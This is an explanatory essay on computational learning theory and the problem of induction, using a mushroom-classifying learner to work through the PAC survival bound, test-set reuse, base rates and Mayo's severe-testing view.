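# Why regularity in the world makes seriously wrong learned hypotheses unlikely to survive testing

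## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of how a learner can use a limited number of examples to find a rule that predicts well. One of its basic results is that a rule that is often wrong will almost certainly give a wrong answer if it is tested on enough examples. According to the argument, a rule that has given no wrong answers over a long run of examples is therefore unlikely to be one that is often wrong. Philosophers are interested in this argument because it bears on the problem of induction, David Hume's question of why past experience should guide expectations about the future. The argument depends on assumptions about both the learner and the world.

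### A learner and her mushrooms

Someone learning which wild mushrooms are edible walks the same woods every autumn with an expert. She picks whatever mushrooms she comes across, and the expert tells her whether each one is edible. After a while she settles on a rule, such as that a mushroom is edible unless it has white gills.

Her rule is a *hypothesis* because it gives a definite prediction for every mushroom she could meet, including those she has not yet seen. Each mushroom is a *case*. The *source* is whatever determines which cases turn up and how often, here some mixture of soil, trees, weather and her walking habits. Learning theorists model the source as a probability distribution, usually written D, and do not assume the learner knows it.

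The *error rate* of a hypothesis is the probability that it is wrong about the next case from the source. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, writes it as Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], where h is the hypothesis, f is the correct classification and x is a case drawn at random from D. If the white-gill rule is wrong about 3 of every 100 mushrooms that turn up in these woods, its error rate is 3 per cent. The *tolerance*, written ε, is the highest error rate she will accept. The rule is *badly wrong* if she has set the tolerance at 1 per cent, but good enough if she has set it at 5 per cent. The error rate ignores how much harm mistakes do, so a rule that classifies a deadly species as edible can still have a tiny error rate if the species is rare.

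She cannot calculate her rule's error rate because she doesn't know the source or the right answer for every mushroom. She has only her observations so far. A hypothesis *survives* if it agrees with every observation made so far (this is usually called being "consistent" in the literature).

The *candidate set* contains all the hypotheses that she is prepared to consider. She might consider only rules of the form "edible if it has these features and lacks those", built from ten yes-or-no features such as white gills or a ring on the stem. Each rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to write one. These rules cover a very small part of what is possible. Ten features allow 1,024 different descriptions of a mushroom, so a learner who considered every way of labelling those descriptions "edible" or "poisonous" would have 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates.

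### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A badly wrong hypothesis errs often. Each new case has a chance greater than ε of showing the mistake.
2. The source produces cases independently of one another, and it does not change between the time of learning and the time of use.
3. So a badly wrong hypothesis very probably meets a case that exposes it soon, and it then no longer survives.
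4. So a hypothesis that has survived many observations is unlikely to be badly wrong.

Step 1 only unpacks the definition of "badly wrong", so nobody could reasonably dispute it. Step 2, the *same-source assumption*, is a factual claim that could be false. The expert might steer the learner past every white-gilled mushroom that happens to be edible, in which case her rule would survive for as long as the walks went on. The textbook chapter *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that an adversary who picks the examples can hold back exactly those that would separate good hypotheses from bad ones, and that random selection makes this very unlikely. The assumption can also fail if the learner moves. In Servedio's example, an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah may find the knowledge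 useless in a rain forest.

Given steps 1 and 2, step 3 is a matter of multiplying probabilities: the chance of escaping exposure shrinks with every further case.

Step 4 moves from the claim that a bad hypothesis is unlikely to survive, which is step 3, to the claim that a surviving hypothesis is unlikely to be bad. The first probability can be small while the second is large. A further difficulty is that the learner chose her rule from the candidate set because it fitted what she had seen, rather than writing it down before the first walk and then testing it. Suppose that nearly all of her 59,049 candidates are badly wrong and that each of these has one chance in a thousand of surviving the season. On average, about 59 bad rules will then survive by luck, and she may well have picked one of them.

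Learning theory deals with the second difficulty through a theorem, here called the *survival bound*, that limits the probability that *any* badly wrong member of the candidate set survives a given number m of observations. The bound holds even though the learner chooses a rule after seeing the data, but it requires more observations when the candidate set is larger. It does not by itself give the probability that the particular rule she chose is a good one.

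### Why "probably" and why "approximately"

The standard name for this kind of guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A hypothesis is approximately correct if its error rate is at most ε. A learning method is probably approximately correct if it yields an approximately correct hypothesis with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a second small number chosen by the learner. So ε limits how often the learned hypothesis may be wrong later, and δ limits how often untypical examples may lead the method to a bad hypothesis.

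In a 2013 book review for SIAM News, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, explains why both hedges are necessary. His example is a learner trying to work out what a mammal is from a sample of animals, each correctly labelled "a mammal" or "not a mammal". The sample probably includes no platypuses or echidnas, which are mammals that lay eggs, so the learner may conclude that mammals have hair, are warm-blooded, suckle their young and bear them live. This rule fits every animal in the sample. It is false, but it is wrong only about platypuses and echidnas, so it is approximately correct.

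The example also shows why the argument works. The live-bearing rule survives because platypuses are rare in the source, and for the same reason it will seldom be wrong about later animals. If platypuses were common, the rule would often be wrong about later animals, but the learner would very likely have met a platypus already and dropped it. She might have to examine every animal to exclude all such rare exceptions, so the theory requires only approximate correctness.

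"Probably" allows for an unrepresentative sample. There is a small chance that a random sample of mammals contains only platypuses and echidnas. A learner with that sample might reasonably add egg-laying to the definition of a mammal, and that rule would be wrong about nearly every mammal she met later. More observations make such a sample less likely, but no method of learning from random samples can rule it out.

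Davis then changes the source so that 99.9 per cent of the mammals it produces are platypuses and echidnas. The learner will now probably conclude that mammals lay eggs, and relative to this source she will be approximately correct. "Approximately correct" means only that her rule is seldom wrong about mammals from this source, not that it is correct about mammals in general. The guarantee therefore holds for any source, and the learner needs no prior opinion about the source, because her rule is judged on mammals from the same source as her examples.

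### Where the argument comes from

Hume raised the underlying question in the eighteenth century. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, illustrates it with ravens. If someone has sampled 500 ravens and every one was black, what grounds does that give for expecting the 501st to be black? The inference seems to need a further premise, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which commentators call the Uniformity Principle. Hume found no argument that could support it. Logic alone cannot establish the principle because, as Hume wrote, "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*). Experience cannot establish it either, because the inference that nature will stay uniform since it has been uniform so far already assumes the principle.

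Philosophers read the problem of induction in stronger and weaker ways. The strongest version, as Zhao writes in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, is that no rule of inductive inference is well justified without assumptions. The weakest is a challenge to state good inductive rules and apply them. The PAC argument relies on assumptions, so as it stands it does not answer the strongest version. Aaronson claims only that it describes a nontrivial class of situations in which induction will work with high probability. This leaves open whether anyone can justify believing that the actual world is such a situation.

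The mathematical treatment goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), by Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard. Valiant wanted to know what a machine could learn in a feasible number of steps, and he placed no restriction on how examples are distributed in nature. He illustrated the central lemma with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles. If every marble is of a different type, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest. But if there are only S types, a sample of moderate size will, with probability above 99 per cent, include types that account for at least 99 per cent of the marbles, whatever the proportions. By Valiant's formula, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, where 1/h is both the largest share of marbles whose types the sample may miss and the permitted chance of failure. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws, however many marbles the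 urn holds. Valiant used one number for both purposes to keep the statements simple, but noted that two, corresponding to the later ε and δ, would be more precise.

The model in the 1984 paper is not quite the PAC model that textbooks usually credit to it. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) sets out the differences. In the mushroom example, Valiant's learner sees only edible specimens, may ask the expert about any mushroom she can describe, and must end with a rule that never passes a poisonous mushroom as edible, though it may reject some edible ones. The present-day PAC learner sees both edible and poisonous specimens and may make either kind of mistake.

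This changes what she can learn. If there are unlimited varieties of mushroom, her candidate set could contain "all are edible" and, for each variety, "all but this one are edible". A PAC learner can guess that all are edible until she meets an exception. If the exception is common she will soon meet it, and if it is rare her guess is approximately correct. Valiant's original learner can't risk this guess, because wrongly accepting even one variety counts as failure, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that she cannot learn this candidate set. The four steps above use the modern version, which allows a small rate of either kind of error.

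The phrasing in terms of exposure comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, where they write that a "seriously wrong" hypothesis will almost certainly be "found out" after a small number of examples. Möller and Özcep give the principle in nearly the same words in their lecture slides, *Web-Mining Agents Computational Learning Theory*, for which that textbook is the assigned reading. Directly beneath it, they add that a hypothesis consistent with a large enough set of examples is "unlikely to be seriously wrong". They make this move from step 3 to step 4 without comment, although they later prove a bound that covers the whole candidate set.

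Philosophers learned of the PAC framework mainly through Gilbert Harman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), he introduced it in his Nicod lectures and developed it in a 2007 book with Sanjeev Kulkarni. Valiant discussed its connection with induction in *Probably Approximately Correct* (2013), a book for general readers. Children who have seen a few apples or chairs classify new ones correctly and with striking agreement. Unlike Hume, Valiant aims to explain this success scientifically, as a reproducible natural phenomenon. He concedes that induction is "not logically fail-safe", because nobody should expect earlier generalizations to hold if the world suddenly changes.

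Valiant names two conditions under which generalization can succeed. The Invariance Assumption is that the circumstances in which the learner applies a rule do not differ fundamentally from those in which she learned it. The same-source assumption also rules out such a change, and it further requires the cases to be independent. The Learnable Regularity Assumption is that the world contains a pattern of a kind the learner can find. In the terms used here, this means that some member of a suitably limited candidate set predicts well.

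Zhang and Wang's lecture notes, *CS 228* (2020), record an example from Valiant's 2020 Harvard course that needs two assumptions. Someone has marked half of the whole numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ as positive, and a learner sees the correct labels for 300 numbers. With no assumptions, she can conclude nothing about any other number, because every way of labelling the rest is still possible. The first assumption is that some computer program only 100 bits long gives all the right labels. The second is that the 300 examples and the later test cases come independently from one distribution. If both hold, then, except with a probability of less than one in a million, every 100-bit program that fits all 300 examples will be right on at least three quarters of later cases.

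The four steps do not include learnable regularity, and the elimination of bad hypotheses does not depend on it. Servedio considers a world where a new toss of a fair coin determines each example's label. Every rule in that world is wrong about half the time, so observations would quickly rule out each one, as in step 3. After enough observations, the learner would very probably have no hypothesis left.

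## Why a badly wrong hypothesis rarely agrees with many observations

### One hypothesis, written down in advance

Suppose the mushroom learner writes down her white-gill rule before her first walk and keeps to it, and that the rule's error rate in these woods is 5 per cent. The rule then has a 0.95 chance of being right about the first mushroom. Because the source produces cases independently, the chance that it is right about both of the first two is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the chance that it is right about all of the first m is 0.95ᵐ. That is about 36 per cent for 20 mushrooms, just under 1 per cent for 90 and about 0.6 per cent for 100.

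A hypothesis with an error rate of at least ε agrees with all m observations with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The textbook chapter *Machine Learning* compares this to tossing a biased coin that lands heads with probability ε and getting tails m times in a row. In the chapter's example, a rule for spotting spam misclassifies 4 out of 16 emails. Each email drawn at random contradicts the rule with probability one quarter, so the rule has about a 1 per cent chance of agreeing with all 16 draws.

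A hypothesis with a higher error rate is likely to fail sooner. A hypothesis's chance of agreeing with every observation falls below 1 per cent after 7 observations if its error rate is 50 per cent, after 90 if it is 5 per cent, and after 4,603 if it is 0.1 per cent.

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the cases are independent. Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 15*, gives the example of a sample that consists of one randomly chosen case repeated many times. A rule with a 5 per cent error rate has a 95 per cent chance of being right about that case, and if it is, it agrees with the whole sample, however long, so a hundred such observations provide no more evidence than one.

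### A hypothesis chosen because it fits

The calculation no longer holds if the learner picks her rule after seeing the mushrooms. In the extreme case, she could memorise them and call a mushroom edible only if it exactly matches one the expert has already called edible. *Machine Learning* uses a rule of this kind to illustrate overfitting, which means fitting the observations well while predicting new cases badly. The memorised rule is certain to survive, whatever its error rate, because she built it from the observations used to test it.

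Less blatant kinds of choice have the same effect. Suppose she considers only rules of the form "poisonous if it shows any of the danger signs on this list", and there are 20 possible signs. Each sign can be on the list or off it, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible lists. Suppose also that every list gives a rule with an error rate of 5 per cent. Any particular list has only a 0.6 per cent chance of agreeing with all 100 mushrooms she checks, but on average about 6,200 lists will do so by luck. If she searches for a list that fits, she can expect to find one, and its error rate will still be 5 per cent.

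With more observations, the average number of badly wrong hypotheses that survive by luck falls to about 37 after 200 mushrooms, one after 270 and 0.006 after 370.

### Adding up the chances

If the average number of survivors is 0.006, the probability that there is even one is at most 0.6 per cent, because the average can't be smaller than the probability of at least one. Hladká and Holub (2011), in *Introduction to Machine Learning (in Natural Language Processing)*, turn this into a general proof. Let k be the number of badly wrong hypotheses in the candidate set. Each survives with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the probability that at least one survives is at most k(1 − ε)ᵐ. The learner doesn't know k, but it can't be larger than |H|, the number of hypotheses in the whole candidate set. The survival bound is therefore:

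Probability that any badly wrong candidate survives ≤ |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ

Adding the chances in this way gives what is called a union bound, which is never lower than the true probability that at least one of the candidates survives, even when their results are related. For example, two lists that differ only in one very rare danger sign will nearly always give the same answers, so they will usually survive or fail together. The sum counts twice the cases in which both survive, which makes it higher than the true probability.

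The bound also holds however the learner searches. *Machine Learning* describes a quick method that suits the danger signs. She starts with all 20 signs on the list and crosses off any that appear on an edible mushroom. If any list fits the observations, her final list does. The bound applies to this list even though she used every observation to build it, because the bound covers all 2²⁰ lists at once.

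To find out how many observations she needs, the learner chooses δ, the highest probability she will accept that some badly wrong candidate is still surviving. She then needs |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ to be no larger than δ. Since 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), it is enough that |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

For 2²⁰ candidates, a tolerance of 5 per cent and a δ of 1 per cent, the simpler formula gives 20 × (13.86 + 4.61), or 370 observations after rounding up. Solving the original inequality exactly gives 361, so with the simpler formula she checks nine more mushrooms than she needs to.

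Hladká and Holub work out a case that matches the 59,049 rules of the form "edible if it has these features and lacks those". With ten features, a tolerance of 10 per cent and a δ of 5 per cent, 140 observations are enough. The same bound applies to the example of the 2¹⁰⁰ computer programs of 100 bits. It gives 2¹⁰⁰ × 0.75³⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100 million, which is below the one in a million stated in that example.

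### Why only the logarithm of the candidate set matters

The formula gives these sample sizes:

| Number of candidates | Tolerance ε | δ | Sufficient observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59,049 | 5% | 1% | 312 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 5% | 1% | 370 |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 5% | 1% | 647 |
| 2²⁰ | 5% | one in a million | 554 |
| 2²⁰ | 1% | 1% | 1,847 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 5% | 1% | 14,288 |

Going from a million candidates to a trillion less than doubles the number of observations needed. New candidates add to the expected number of lucky survivors, while each new observation multiplies that number by at most 0.95. About 14 observations are enough to halve it, so a learner who doubles her candidate set can compensate with 14 more mushrooms. Twenty extra danger signs double the set twenty times, and 277 more mushrooms are enough to compensate.

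Lowering δ, the allowed probability that a seriously wrong hypothesis passes every test, takes few extra observations, because the chance of passing falls exponentially as observations accumulate. Halving the tolerated error rate roughly doubles the number of observations needed, because a rule that errs half as often takes about twice as long to expose.

The logarithm of |H| is proportional to the number of yes-or-no choices needed to single out one candidate, so the bound can also be stated in terms of the length of each hypothesis's description. When there are infinitely many candidates, counting them gives no useful bound, so Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues use the VC dimension instead in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*.

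The logarithm helps little when the learner considers all 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of labelling the 1,024 possible descriptions, as in the last row of the table. The bound then requires nearly 14 times as many observations as there are descriptions. If all the descriptions were equally common, she would almost certainly have seen every one of them by then and would have nothing left to predict.

### Which premise each line uses

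| Line of the proof | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| A badly wrong candidate is right about any one observation with probability at most 1 − ε. | The definition of "badly wrong", and observations that come from the source to which the error rate refers |
| It is right about all m observations with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. | Independent cases |
| The probability that any badly wrong candidate survives is at most the number of candidates times (1 − ε)ᵐ. | A finite candidate set, fixed before the observations |
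| With enough observations, this is at most δ. | Arithmetic |
| Except with probability δ, every surviving candidate will have an error rate of at most ε in later use. | A source that stays the same |

The learner chooses the candidate set, but the same-source assumption is about the world, or about how she collects mushrooms. The last line describes her chances before she starts collecting, not the probability that a particular surviving hypothesis is accurate.

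A learner can easily break the condition that the candidate set is fixed in advance. If no list of danger signs fits, she may decide to consider smell as well, and then find a rule that works. Her candidate set therefore included, from the start, both the 2²⁰ lists and any other rules she would have been willing to try if they failed, and |H| has to count them all.

The proof doesn't assume that a good hypothesis exists, so *Machine Learning* states the theorem for any finite candidate set, whether or not it contains the correct rule. If all 2²⁰ lists are badly wrong, the learner will most likely have none left after 370 mushrooms.

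Hladká and Holub also give a bound for a learner who has to settle for the candidate with the fewest mistakes. With (1/(2ε²))(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) observations, the chance that any candidate's error rate exceeds its observed share of mistakes by more than ε is at most δ. For 2²⁰ candidates, with ε at 5 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, that is 3,694 observations, compared with 370 when the chosen candidate has made no mistakes. The second case needs fewer observations because a single mistake is enough to rule a candidate out.

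### Valiant's urn

The same reasoning applies to Valiant's urn of marbles, where there are no right or wrong answers. Suppose an urn holds a million marbles of at most five kinds, in unknown proportions. Someone draws 100 at random, replacing each one before drawing the next. What fraction of the marbles in the urn are of the kinds she has seen?

A kind is common if it makes up at least 5 per cent of the urn. The probability that 100 draws all miss a given common kind is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. There are at most five common kinds, so the probability of missing at least one of them is just under 3 per cent at most. She can therefore be 97 per cent confident that every kind she has missed makes up less than 5 per cent of the urn. She must have seen at least one kind, so she has missed at most four. Together these make up less than 20 per cent of the marbles, so the kinds she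 has seen make up at least 80 per cent.

A common kind that never appears in the 100 draws corresponds to a badly wrong hypothesis that survives testing, and the limit of five kinds corresponds to the limit on the candidate set.

Valiant's own 1984 proof counts the draws that turn up a new kind instead of summing over the kinds. As long as the unseen kinds make up at least 1 per cent of the urn, each draw has at least a 1 per cent chance of turning up a new one. Which kinds are new depends on the earlier draws, but this minimum chance holds whatever those draws were. The urn contains only S kinds, so at most S draws can turn up a new one, and a long run of draws is therefore very unlikely to leave 1 per cent or more of the urn unseen.

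### Why a fresh test needs no limit on the candidates

A learner with a huge set of candidate rules can avoid collecting thousands of mushrooms by choosing a rule however she likes and then giving it a fresh test, meaning a test on observations that played no part in choosing it.

Suppose she picks one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible labellings, whether by studying last autumn's mushrooms or by guessing, and then checks it against 90 new mushrooms. If the rule's error rate is 5 per cent or more, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting all 90 right. The number of rules she considered doesn't affect this bound, because she chose one before the test and tests only that one. The same is true of the memorised rule. If new edible mushrooms often differ from the ones she memorised, it will soon classify one as inedible.

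In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) say that the usual practice in machine learning works because of this independence between rule and test. Practitioners split their data at random, use one part to find a predictor, and estimate its accuracy on the other part, called the "holdout" or test set. To warn of what can happen without the split, the paper cites a simulation by the statistician David Freedman. He selected the variables that seemed related to an outcome, then fitted a statistical model to them on the same data. The results showed significant relationships even when none existed.

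Observations that the learner keeps for the test can't help her find a rule, and if the rule fails, she learns only that she needs another. The test also still depends on the same-source assumption, since 90 mushrooms from one wood can't test a rule for a different wood.

### What happens when she reuses the test

A learner whose rule has failed may try another on the same 90 mushrooms. If she tries 100 rules, each with an error rate of 5 per cent, about one will pass by luck on average. The 100 rules now form a candidate set, so the survival bound applies to all of them together. To bring the risk that any of them passes back down to 1 per cent, she needs 185 test mushrooms instead of 90.

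That is still a modest requirement, but it assumes that she drew up the list before the test. Usually each result influences what she tries next. Dwork and colleagues show how to count the candidates in that case. Suppose she learns only whether each rule passed or failed, and carries on either way. After 20 tests there are 2²⁰ possible sequences of results, and each might lead her to a different next rule. Adding up the chances over all of them multiplies the risk for that next rule by up to 2²⁰. She is back to about a million candidates, so she needs about 370 test mushrooms to be safe.

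How much repeated testing weakens the evidence therefore depends on how much the test has revealed to her. If she stops at the first pass, every earlier test must have been a failure, so a hundred tests count as just 100 candidates. If instead she learns how many of the 90 mushrooms each rule got right, every test has 91 possible results, and three tests allow 753,571 different histories. If she looks at the individual mistakes and adjusts her rule to remove them, the test set has become ordinary training data. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the strict view that once information from a test set has reached the person building the model, the set ["can never be a true test set again"].

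The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and retiring each one from testing after a round of use.

Testing each model on a new test set keeps the error estimates reliable but requires many more cases than reusing one set. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for measuring the error rates of a series of models to within a chosen margin. For 100 models fixed beforehand, one test set of 1,981 cases is enough to measure every error rate to within 5 percentage points, with at most a 1 per cent chance that any estimate is off by more. If each model depends on the results of the one before, that guarantee no longer holds, and a new test set for every model takes about 198,000 cases in total.

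A less demanding solution is to limit what each test reveals. Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure that checks hypotheses against the test set for the analyst. If a hypothesis does about as well on the test set as on the training data, the procedure reports only that the two results agree. Otherwise, it gives her a score with random noise added. The number of hypotheses she can safely check grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as not too many of them overfit. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) developed a related method for public leaderboards in machine learning competitions, where entrants can submit repeatedly and adjust to their scores.

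Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), the worst-case error in such scores grows like √(k/n) for k adaptively chosen models and n test cases. Leaving constants aside, scores could be off by about 10 percentage points after 500 models. But when researchers collected new test images by the original procedure, the models that had done best on the old images also did best on the new ones.

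*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that scores generally dropped on the new images, but that adaptive reuse explained little or none of the drop. Newer models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, yet they still scored higher on the new one. The paper's title gives model similarity as the explanation, which fits the way the union bound overcounts. Models that make mostly the same mistakes tend to pass or fail together, so hundreds of them provide far fewer than hundreds of separate chances for a lucky pass.

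## Whether a hypothesis that has survived is probably right

Suppose the learner's white-gill rule has now agreed with 100 mushrooms. A rule with a 5 per cent error rate has only a 0.6 per cent chance of doing that. The chance that her rule is that bad, given that it has survived, may be different, because it also depends on the *base rate*, meaning how common good rules were to begin with.

### How the base rate changes the answer

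In a simplified example, 10,000 learners each write down one rule and then check it against 100 mushrooms. Every rule either never errs or errs 5 per cent of the time.

If half of the rules are errorless, all 5,000 of them survive, along with about 30 of the 5,000 bad ones. About 0.6 per cent of the survivors are then bad, so the learner's hasty conclusion happens to be right. If only one rule in a hundred is errorless, an equally demanding test leaves 100 good rules and about 59 of the 9,900 bad ones, so about 37 per cent of the survivors are bad.

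Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If g is the share of rules that are errorless and s is the probability that a bad rule survives, then:

Probability that a survivor is bad = (1 − g)s / ((1 − g)s + g)

With s equal to 0.95ᵐ after m observations, the results are:

| Share of rules that are errorless | Survivor is bad, after 100 observations | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.6% | 0.004% | under 0.001% |
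| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 3.4% | 0.02% |
| 1 in a million | 99.98% | 97% | 17% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More observations can make up for a low base rate. If good rules are already rare and become ten times rarer, observing about 45 more mushrooms compensates. But if there are no good rules at all, more observations don't help. Hitchcock makes the general point in *The Thomas-Nolt Dispute* that evidence may be very likely under one hypothesis and very unlikely under all its competitors without making that hypothesis very probable.

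The survival bound, which covers a whole candidate set, has the same limitation. Suppose learners work on 1,000 different classification problems, each with enough observations to keep the risk that a badly wrong rule survives to at most 1 per cent. On average, such a rule will survive in at most 10 of the problems. If every candidate set contains an errorless rule, every learner ends up with a rule, and at most about 10 of the 1,000 are badly wrong. If only 20 of the candidate sets contain an errorless rule, learners may adopt 20 good rules and 10 bad ones, so a third of the adopted rules could be badly wrong.

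In this example, the learners could estimate the largest share of their adopted rules that could be badly wrong without knowing the base rate, by counting how often at least one candidate survives. If this happens in half of the problems, at most about 2 per cent of the adopted rules are badly wrong. But someone with a single problem can't make this estimate, because they have no such record.

### A world of coin tosses

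In the coin-toss world, a fair coin settles the right answer for each mushroom, so the base rate of good rules is zero and any rule that survives testing is bad. A rule written down in advance has one chance in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, of agreeing with 20 observations. If a million learners each test one rule, about one rule will survive. It will still give the wrong answer for about half of the untested mushrooms, because the first 20 tosses have no influence on the later ones.

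A learner who does not know what sort of world she lives in is better off. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that her rule is errorless, and that otherwise a fair coin toss decides each answer. After her rule predicts 20 answers correctly, Bayes' rule puts the probability that coin tosses decide the answers at about 0.1 per cent. She would still think the coin more likely only if she had initially given her rule less than about one chance in a million.

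A learner can easily start out with such an opinion without noticing. To be impartial, she might treat all 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of labelling the possible descriptions as equally probable. After she has seen mushrooms of 20 different descriptions, the next new description is edible in half of the labellings that still fit and poisonous in the other half. Her forecast for a new description stays at fifty-fifty however many she has seen, as if she were certain that each label was set by a coin toss. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this result.

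She can therefore learn only if she gives some possibilities more weight than others before she looks, for instance by favouring rules with short descriptions. Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, credits Hume with this discovery. On Howson's reading, a sound inductive inference needs at least one assumption besides the data, and it must favour some of the possibilities that fit the data over others. Howson argues that we can use the rules of probability to reason from such assumptions, much as we use deductive logic to reason from premises, but that we cannot use those rules to justify the assumptions.

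### Whether most samples resemble their population

The philosophers Donald Williams, in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), and David Stove, in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986), tried to justify induction without an assumption of this kind. They used a gap in Hume's argument that logic alone cannot justify induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that argument does not rule out a proof that an inductive conclusion is very probable, though not certain.

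Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, set out and defend the argument. Someone who knows only that 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red should be 99 per cent confident of drawing a red one. Similarly, the vast majority of possible samples of 1,000 ravens contain roughly the same proportion of black birds as the whole raven population, whatever that proportion is. Collecting 1,000 ravens is therefore like drawing one ball from a barrel in which each ball is a possible sample and nearly all match the population. So if 95 per cent of the ravens collected are black, then probably about 95 per cent of all ravens are.

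*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* reports that, in Stove's version, at least 99 per cent of all samples of 250,000 come within one percentage point of the population's true proportion. This figure follows from Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result which implies that at most a fraction 2,500/n of samples of size n miss by a percentage point or more. When n is 250,000, that fraction is 1 per cent.

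The argument also applies to the white-gill rule if the proportion is the share of mushrooms that the rule classifies correctly. If the rule is right about every mushroom in a large sample, it is probably right about nearly all the mushrooms in the woods. This would show, without a base rate, that rules that survive testing are rarely bad.

Most critics have objected that the argument ignores how the sample was collected. Giaquinto, reviewing Stove's book in 1987, imagined that many ravens are not black but live in remote places where people seldom see them. Most possible samples would still match the population, but the samples people actually collect would not.

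Campbell and Franklin reply that a reasoner can rely on her sample if she has no reason to think it biased, even if she doesn't know that it is unbiased. Suppose a dog fetches a ball from the barrel with 99 red balls. She should expect a red ball if she has no reason to suspect that someone has trained the dog to avoid red, because the dog might just as well have learned to avoid some other colour. If she knows that the dog has been trained to avoid red, she should not. They add that even someone who has sampled at random needs this kind of inference, because she still has to argue that most samples drawn this way match the population and that hers therefore probably does.

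*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* shows why the inference needs some restriction on what else the reasoner believes. An urn might hold 999 white balls in one compartment and a single black ball in another. If the reasoner knows that she is reaching into the compartment with the black ball, she should not expect to draw a white one, even though 99.9 per cent of the balls in the urn are white. Campbell and Franklin can accept this case, since she has a reason to think that her draw is untypical.

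The contents of a sample can also give her reason to think it is misleading, even if she drew it at random. Suppose a warehouse holds ten million barrels. One contains only black balls, and in each of the others half the balls are black. She picks a barrel at random and draws 20 balls, replacing each before the next draw. Before she looks at them, she can be more than 99 per cent confident that the proportion of black balls in her sample is within 30 percentage points of the proportion in the barrel. Then she sees that all 20 are black. A half-black barrel produces such a sample about once in a million tries, but half-black barrels are ten million times as common as all-black ones. There is now about a 90 per cent chance that her barrel is half black and her sample is misleading.

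Campbell and Franklin could answer that her knowledge of the warehouse gives her a reason to distrust this sample, and that most people who study ravens have no such knowledge. The dispute is then about what she should think if she knows nothing about how common the different barrels are. Campbell and Franklin would let her remain confident that her sample matches the barrel. But if she is still 99 per cent confident after drawing 20 black balls, she is in effect assuming that mostly black barrels are not extremely rare. That is an assumption about base rates, so Howson seems to be right that the argument needs one.

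The sampling argument also deals with only one property at a time. In most samples, the white-gill rule gets about the same share of mushrooms right as it does among all the mushrooms, but every sample is unrepresentative in some respect. So the argument alone does not cover a rule that the learner chose because it fitted her sample, such as the memorised one.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks that scientists need to know how well they have tested a hypothesis, and that they usually neither have nor need a probability that it is true. Under her severity requirement, data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that probably would have found it false if it were false (Mayo 2025, *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*). Mayo (1997), in *Error Statistics and Learning From Error*, calls the underlying reasoning "arguing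 from error". If a procedure is very likely to reveal an error when there is one, and it reveals none, we have grounds for saying that the error is absent.

If the learner wrote down her white-gill rule in advance, 100 mushrooms are a severe test of the claim that its error rate is below 5 per cent, because a rule with a higher error rate would have failed with a probability of more than 99 per cent. They are a poor test of the claim that its error rate is below 0.1 per cent, because a rule with exactly that error rate would pass about 90 per cent of the time. Mayo stresses that a test is severe only in relation to a particular claim. The memorised rule was certain to survive, so it has not passed a severe test of any claim.

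Howson objected in 1997 that a hypothesis can pass a severe test and still be very improbable. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier, 2025) reviews the debate that followed. In Dethier's version of Howson's example, one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test for it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the person tested has the disease. Out of 100,000 people, about 95 of the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do about 4,995 of the 99,900 without it. Someone who tests positive therefore has less than a 2 per cent chance of having the disease. Howson wrote that if you infer the disease from a positive result, "you will be wrong nearly all the time".

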